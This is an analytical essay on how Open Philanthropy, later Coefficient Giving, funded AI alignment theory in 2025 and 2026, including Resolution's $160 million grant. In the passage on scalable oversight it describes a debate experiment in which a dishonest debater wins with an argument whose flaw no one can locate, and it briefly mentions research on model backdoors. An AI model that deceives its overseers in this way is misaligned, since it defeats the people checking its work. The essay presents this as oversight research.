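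Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP* describes how it reviewed the 120 proposals. A small team read every abstract and dropped about 40% of the proposals. Reviewers spent three to four hours on each written evaluation of the remaining 73, and Open Philanthropy eventually funded four projects for $10.8 million. Its evaluations correlated very little with the NIH's. Yet when the team scored abstracts from twelve NIH winners blindly, the abstracts averaged a respectable 3.6 out of 5.

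Two competent groups can evidently disagree about the same proposals without either having a blind spot. If outside theorists liked some of the proposals that Open Philanthropy refused, that alone would prove very little. A blind re-review by theorists and experimenters would also need a comparison group and several safeguards:

1. Match each refused theory proposal from 2021 to 2024 with a refused experimental proposal of similar size.
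2. Hide the applicants' institutions and Open Philanthropy's decisions from the judges, as well as the names.
3. Have five judges score each proposal separately.
4. Give the same proposals, this time with names, to another five judges.
5. Compare the average scores with any refusal notes that survive.

If theory scored no better than the matched experiments, we would have little reason to think Open Philanthropy had neglected good theory in particular. If theory scored much better, the notes would be the most useful evidence. Notes about lack of time would support the first explanation, and notes that misdescribed the research would support a blind spot. If unknown theorists did well anonymously but badly under their own names, reliance on reputation would be a likely cause. If theorists scored theory high and experimenters scored it low, that would suggest the original disagreement was about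 the value of theory, and adding judges wouldn't resolve it.

Several judges are necessary because individual scores are noisy. In an experiment described in *Peer review in context*, new reviewers assessed 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, and the outcome depended heavily on who happened to review them. At ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, each reviewer ranks about ten proposals for observing time. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that about 26% of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another.

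Averaging reduces this noise. If the scores of any two judges have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k judges is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r at 0.3, one judge has a reliability of 0.30 and five have 0.68. Reliability then rises more slowly, reaching only 0.81 with ten judges. Sorrell and colleagues (2018), whom Wang cites, found no material gain past four reviewers when they used reviews to predict a funding board's decisions. The judges should also work alone. In another study that Wang cites, two panels discussed the same 65 proposals, and afterwards they agreed with each other no more closely than simple averages of their members' earlier scores would have.

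One judge's enthusiasm for a refused theorist's proposal may be weak evidence that the funder was wrong, though the theorist's supporters may want to count it. Some funders give each reviewer a "golden ticket", which can rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang simulated this rule on 10,625 rejected submissions to a machine learning conference by picking papers with one unusually high score, and compared them with the rejected papers that had the best average scores. When each method rescued a tenth as many papers as the conference had accepted, the papers with the best averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the golden-ticket papers, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

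The result concerns conference papers rather than grants, and citations may be a poor measure of foundational work. The reviewers could also give as many high scores as they liked, so a Manifund regrantor who commits part of a limited budget to a theorist may know more than a reviewer who gives a high score. Still, the result is a good reason to judge the re-review by its averages, and it casts some doubt on the small funders' reliance on one enthusiastic evaluator.

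There may be too few old proposals for a clear answer. Suppose the judges put 30% of refused theory proposals and 15% of refused experiments above the funder's bar. With 60 proposals of each kind, that difference would be about twice its standard error of 7.5 percentage points, just enough to detect. With 20 of each kind, it could easily be due to chance. At three and a half hours per evaluation, five judges would need 2,100 hours in total to score all 120 anonymous proposals, which is more than one person's working year. Scoring the named versions would take another 2,100 hours.

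Anonymity would be hard to achieve. The NIH (2024) has piloted a process that withholds the identity of investigators and institutions until the last phase of review. That is practical in a field with thousands of laboratories, but in alignment theory, a proposal about infra-Bayesian learning more or less identifies its author. Anonymous review would work better for theory about neural networks, where the blind spot charge is also stronger. Judges in 2026 would also know which agendas have since attracted money, and would find that hard to ignore when guessing how a proposal looked in 2022.

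An experiment on new proposals would avoid the problem of hindsight. Several public funders already choose among borderline applications partly by lottery, beginning with New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that randomisation also lets funders measure what their funding caused. Coefficient Giving could randomise who examines a proposal instead of who gets the money. Half of its new theory proposals would go through the usual process, and the other half would first go to an outside theorist, who would carefully explain the research to the staff in writing. If the staff then funded many more proposals from that half, that would show they had lacked time or knowledge, whereas continued rejections after reading the explanations would show they were skeptical.

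## What the large theory grants of 2025 and 2026 show

Open Philanthropy first supported Timaeus in January 2025. Eighteen months later, now named Coefficient Giving, it committed $160 million to a group Timaeus had helped found. Whatever had kept its theory grants small must have weakened in between. It is hard to identify the cause because the funder's staff and budget, the supply of theorists and AI itself all changed over the same period.

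### Scott Aaronson's group in Texas

According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Texas at Austin a three-year grant of $1.65 million for research that connects AI safety with computational complexity theory. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* dates the grant to May 2025. It funds a group led by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who previously worked at OpenAI. The grant comes to $550,000 a year, slightly less per year than the one the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received in November 2022.

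Aaronson wrote in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that the group would study interpretability, how models behave on unfamiliar kinds of data, and cryptographic backdoors, which are hidden behaviours as hard to find as a code is to break. It would also act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science. Some of his students were already working closely with ARC, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was also a former student of his.

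Readers of Aaronson's blog raised familiar doubts. One asked whether alignment theory could get anywhere without a theory of deep learning. Another worried that theoretical computer scientists were shaping their research to look important. Aaronson accepted that theory would play a smaller part than experiment. But he repeated an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others had made to him when he joined OpenAI in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when the concern is safety.

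Aaronson had also produced a practical result at OpenAI, a way to watermark a model's text so that software could later recognise it. OpenAI never deployed it, but he says Google DeepMind now uses something very similar. In 2017, Daniel Dewey had looked for roughly this kind of connection to real systems in MIRI's work, although a watermark does nothing to align a model.

### Resolution's programme

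Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160m commitment* (2026) reported its $160 million grant on 10 July. Resolution says $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. Coefficient Giving is the only initial funder and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

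Three of the seven founders came from the Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and four from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new group, was AISI's chief scientist. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

The founders named five areas that interest them, and expect to begin with only some of them:

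| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | complexity theory and experiments on debate and related methods |
| Learning theory | singular learning theory and other theories of deep learning |
| Heuristic arguments | estimating rare behaviour and working out what a model knows |
| Game theory | mechanism design and agent foundations |
| Personas | theory and experiments on regular patterns in a model's behaviour |

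Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help supervise AI systems whose work people can't check unaided. Irving told 80,000 Hours about an experiment that shows why he thinks this needs theory. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and had no answer when the dishonest one asked where.

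Irving said this problem is easy to write down as a mathematical model, but nobody has a good solution. Experiments on current AI models can't settle it, because those models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate and a superintelligent debater presumably wouldn't. He wants to work out on paper which debate rules succeed in the mathematical model and which fail, test the better ones in small experiments, and then tell AI companies which to try at full scale.

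Timaeus's mathematics, singular learning theory, would help with a different part of the problem. It might show when during training an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour. It can't determine what that behaviour should be, though oversight research might. The founders think such connections are easy to miss when researchers in separate organisations compare notes every six months, especially if superintelligence is only a few years away.

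Resolution calls this a portfolio of theory and experiment, and is hiring engineers and buying computing power as well as looking for mathematicians. There is no published split of the budget between the two. But if only a tenth of the base amount paid for theory, that would be $10.8 million, more than the $9.2 million Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI and ARC together between 2020 and 2022.

### Who paid for Timaeus before 2026

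Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives most of the funding history. The table also draws on Good Ventures' grant record, *Timaeus*, on Timaeus' fundraising page *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, and on the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

| When | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
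| Autumn 2023 | SFF | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Manifund donors and regrantors, for four projects | $80,680 of the $670,000 requested |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | about $3.5 million, including $1,557,000 in January |
| 2025 | SFF | $276,000, most of it conditional on other donors |

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and AISI also contributed. So small funders seeded Timaeus, and Open Philanthropy scaled it up in two steps. The first came seventeen months after Manifund's regrantors acted, in the month when the money Timaeus had raised by mid-2024 was due to run out. The second, in 2026, was much larger.

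Manifund treats the early grants like shares in a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a return of 53 times. The 20% is a guess, and the return would be 13 times at 5% and 133 times at 50%. The more serious problem is that the calculation counts a grant as a return, when a grant pays for research that may not work. The calculation shows only that early donors correctly guessed what a large funder would later want to fund.

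It is also uncertain what would have happened without the small grants. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, told Manifund that the grants let the group start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". That is valuable, but he didn't say the group would never have existed without them. Murfet already had a university post and a research group in Melbourne working on the same mathematics.

Underfunding was one reason Timaeus did not finish some of its planned work, and changing research priorities were another. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on the four projects for which the group had sought $670,000. Timaeus never started one and never built the backdoor detector promised in another, though someone else independently completed a similar project. The other two led to published papers, partly with money from AISI.

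Adam Gleave, a donor in that round, wrote that he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether it would work. He was somewhat skeptical, because he had seen other elegant approximations of neural networks explain little. He supported Timaeus anyway, because the team had produced a lot quickly and he expected it to change direction if the theory failed. He disclosed that he informally advised the group and that its founder worked from his organisation's office. A funder without a specialist could evidently risk a small grant on Timaeus, so Open Philanthropy's lack of expertise doesn't fully excuse its absence in 2023 and 2024.

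### Jacob Tsimerman's institute

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He is now the scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who build the most advanced models. Its goal is to develop precise methods for quantifying the risks of AI.

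Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million twelve days after its first conversation about the project, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). No one could have evaluated the research, because the visiting mathematicians hadn't yet chosen any. The staff were betting on Tsimerman and on good mathematicians finding useful problems if they met the right people. The purpose of the grant is to recruit mathematicians, whereas in 2017 Dewey had complained that MIRI's work on agent design was poor at attracting machine learning researchers to AI safety.

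### How well each explanation fits

The first grants best support the limited-staff explanation. Jake Mendel joined Open Philanthropy in November 2024, the grants to Timaeus followed in January, and Aaronson's came in May. Mendel had also worked on the subject himself. Timaeus lists a 2023 paper he wrote with Murfet and others, which applied singular learning theory to a small model network. It is unclear who recommended the January grants, and the investigation may have begun before Mendel arrived.

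Resolution looks like a harder case, because Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as the main thing that limits it. But large grants use little staff time per dollar. Suppose two grantmakers worked on nothing but Resolution for six weeks, at 40 hours each a week. Then

$160,000,000 ÷ 480 hours ≈ $333,000 an hour,

about twenty times the average rate implied by Luke Muehlhauser's 2026 estimate. An overworked funder that had passed over theorists because they asked for small sums would have had no such reason to pass over Resolution. On this account, what had been missing was an applicant big enough to be worth the time, as well as someone able to judge the work.

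The grants are also consistent with considered skepticism. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for funding Timaeus was that singular learning theory might explain how training data and a model's design determine the way it generalises, which is a question about real networks. The evidence had also improved. Timaeus measures the local learning coefficient, which is closely related to the λ in the free energy formula and reflects how far one can disturb a network's parameters before its behaviour changes. In 2023 its researchers could measure this in very small models. By mid-2024 they could do so in models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and by early 2025 they had solved the engineering problems of scaling to billions. A skeptic could reasonably have declined to fund this work in 2023 and changed their mind by 2025. However, there is no sign that anyone at Open Philanthropy considered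 the question in 2023.

The choice of recipients fits the suspicion that Open Philanthropy had a blind spot, and noticed theory only when a trusted person pointed to it. The grants went to a well-known professor, the chief scientist of a government institute and a Fields medallist. Timaeus, which was not led by anyone like this, got its first grant within about two months of Open Philanthropy hiring Mendel, a former collaborator of Timaeus's research director. But Mendel brought both contacts and expertise, so his arrival can't show which mattered. Irving's reputation is similarly ambiguous, because he had run research teams before, which any funder giving $160 million should care about.

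### A much larger budget

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover more than the technical grants that Alexander Berger counted in his annual letter. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Theory grants grew faster than total funding. The 2025 grants to Timaeus and Aaronson come to about $5.2 million, or 1.5% of that year's total. The same share of $1 billion in 2026 would be about $15 million, but Resolution and Tsimerman's institute received up to $170 million, or up to 17%. Counting only half of Resolution's grant as theory still gives 9%. The 2025 figure leaves out some theory funded through that year's request for proposals, but even three times the $5.2 million would be only 4.4% of the 2025 total.

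Budget growth therefore can't explain the whole increase, but nearly all of the rest comes from the Resolution grant. Without it, the identified theory spending for 2026 is $10 million, or about 1%, and the apparent change of policy disappears. Both critics and defenders of the funder are drawing large conclusions from that one grant.

Coefficient Giving also became more generous with almost everyone. The majority of its grants over $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. Redwood Research, which does mostly experimental work, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years on the recommendation of Mendel and Matt MacDermott. Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to plan for more computing and higher salaries, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Outside AI, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1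 billion* (2026) describes a gift to a charity evaluator in the same month as Resolution's announcement. A grantmaker who had thought theory slightly below the old funding bar could have approved it in 2026 without changing their mind about theory.

The supply of good applicants had also grown. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) recalled struggling to find worthy applications as an SFF recommender in 2021, but finding an abundance in 2024 and even more in 2025. He was writing about every subject SFF considers, so this is only weak evidence about theorists.

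Other institutions moved towards theory before Coefficient Giving did so on a large scale. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which Irving's team ran, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI later announced its first 60 awards and a total of £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, and described a programme that includes complexity theory, economic theory and game theory. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists many backers, but Coefficient Giving isn't among them. The project let Coefficient Giving, the world's largest AI safety philanthropist, see what Irving's team could do with a grant budget, which may have made it seem safer to back him with a very large sum.

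### AI that can do mathematics

By 2026, AI systems had begun to do research mathematics, which provided an argument for theory that nobody could have made with much confidence in 2022. Resolution's founders cited the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. In May, OpenAI had announced a geometry result by one of its models, apparently this disproof. Tsimerman, who had worked on the problem, called it "a really impressive piece of work".

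If machines can do much of the mathematics, a given number of theorists can get further in the few years that may remain. Resolution's founders also think theory makes automated research easier to trust, because a false result has to get past a proof as well as an experiment. Suppose 5% of the ideas an AI system produces are right, and that a check passes all the right ones but also lets through 10% of the wrong ones. The share of surviving ideas that are right is then

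5 ÷ (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34% after one check, and 5 ÷ (5 + 0.95) ≈ 84% after two.

The second figure is right only if the mistakes in the two checks are unrelated. If the same model writes the proof and the experiment, it may make the same error in both. The founders plan to have models from different companies check one another's work, which should help somewhat.

The founders are cautious about the rest of the argument. Proving a clearly stated theorem is only part of research. Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and if an AI system proved a theorem about the wrong definition of safety, the theorem would be useless even though it was correct. Current models don't have the judgement of the best human researchers, and the founders are "not confident that automation will work in time".

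Still, this argument gives a skeptic a good reason to have changed their mind. If theory has become cheaper and faster, it may be worth funding in 2026 even if declining it in 2022 was right. Critics who treat the Resolution grant as an admission of an earlier mistake overlook this. However, the argument can't explain the first grants. The founders say that coding agents became good enough in late 2025 to run experiments, and that the mathematical progress came in the months before their launch in June 2026. Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus and Aaronson well before then.

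Shorter timelines are a less convincing reason for the change. Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI companies' revenue and personal experience with the systems. By itself, a shorter timeline should count against slow mathematical research. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought in 2016 that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning succeeded within twenty years. Short timelines favour theory only if AI can speed up the research enough, or if they make a funder willing to try almost everything at once.

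### Who judges theory proposals now

The people changed too. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, as METR's *Ajeya Cotra* records. The backgrounds of the current grantmakers and directors are mixed:

| Person | Joined | Background in their official biography |
|---|---|---|
| Max Nadeau | October 2023 | computer science degree, interpretability research |
| Jake Mendel | November 2024 | physics and mathematics degrees, research at Apollo |
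| Matt MacDermott | January 2026 | computer science doctorate, research at LawZero |
| Aidan Ewart | January 2026 | Anthropic Fellow, undergraduate at Bristol |
| Peter Favaloro | before late 2024 | economics, earlier work on choosing causes |
| Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan | 2022 | economics doctorate, earlier work on global health |

Coefficient Giving's biographies of Peter Favaloro and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan list both as programme directors for technical AI safety. Both are economists, though the simpler approval process may mean they need to understand less of the mathematics themselves. Aidan Ewart's biography doesn't mention theory, but short biographies leave a lot out. At least two people in the table, Mendel and MacDermott, have done theoretical research on alignment. MacDermott has published on decision theory and on how to measure whether a system pursues goals.

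MacDermott's arrival makes theory funding less dependent on Mendel, whose newer title puts him on a team that plans for short timelines. Mendel evidently still handles some technical grants, since he and MacDermott recommended Redwood's grant. Theorists can now write to at least two well-informed people, and MacDermott's work on decision theory is close to agent foundations.

### Agent foundations after the large grants

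There is no public sign of a direct grant from Coefficient Giving to CORAL or any other work on infra-Bayesian learning theory. The closest thing to support for agent foundations is an earlier Open Philanthropy grant of $885,000 over two years to the University of Texas at Austin, which Good Ventures describes as AI safety research and field-building led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox. UT Austin says Knox's grant supports foundational research on the beliefs, values and decision-making of artificial agents, which agent foundations researchers also study. But part of the money pays for an institute that brings academics together with the AI safety community, and Knox's other work includes designing rewards for AI systems, which is closer to ordinary machine learning.

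Resolution could do more. Its founders list agent foundations under game theory and think some of the deep ideas in it could improve the training of existing language models. This aim is narrower than a general theory of agency. Whether anyone at Resolution pursues it will depend on the research directors it hires, who will each have considerable freedom to choose a direction.

Resolution also has a small regranting budget for outside research and shared infrastructure. If this were 2% of the base amount, it would be about $2.2 million, more than SFF recommended for the six theory groups in 2025. Theorists whom Coefficient Giving's staff couldn't assess might get Coefficient Giving's money through people who could, which is close to what critics had been asking for, though on a modest scale.

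One of those critics, who had spoken with Coefficient Giving three times, commented on *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. The critic thought the funder was institutionally able to fund the research that people worried about the hard parts of alignment wanted, but mostly didn't because most of its grantmakers didn't understand the problem the way those people did. The critic also partly blamed the theorists, saying that they often can't describe the case for experiments in terms its supporters would accept, and that they usually arrive asking for money. The comment predates MacDermott's arrival and the creation of Resolution. MacDermott's knowledge of decision theory may have narrowed the gap in understanding, but there is still no public sign of a large direct grant for agent foundations.

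Newcomers may even be worse off. Resolution's founders don't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and they admit that recruiting experienced people may leave fewer opportunities for everyone else. LTFF, which used to give such newcomers their first stipends, has closed, and its successor started much smaller. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving looks for people to launch ambitious new organisations, which is a poor fit for someone who wants a year to think about decision theory. Coefficient Giving also expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

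More money may arrive from outside. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the possible next wave at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Chen (2026) reports in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Chen had asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One passed on an AI system's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a crash could hurt SFF's theorists and Resolution at the same time.
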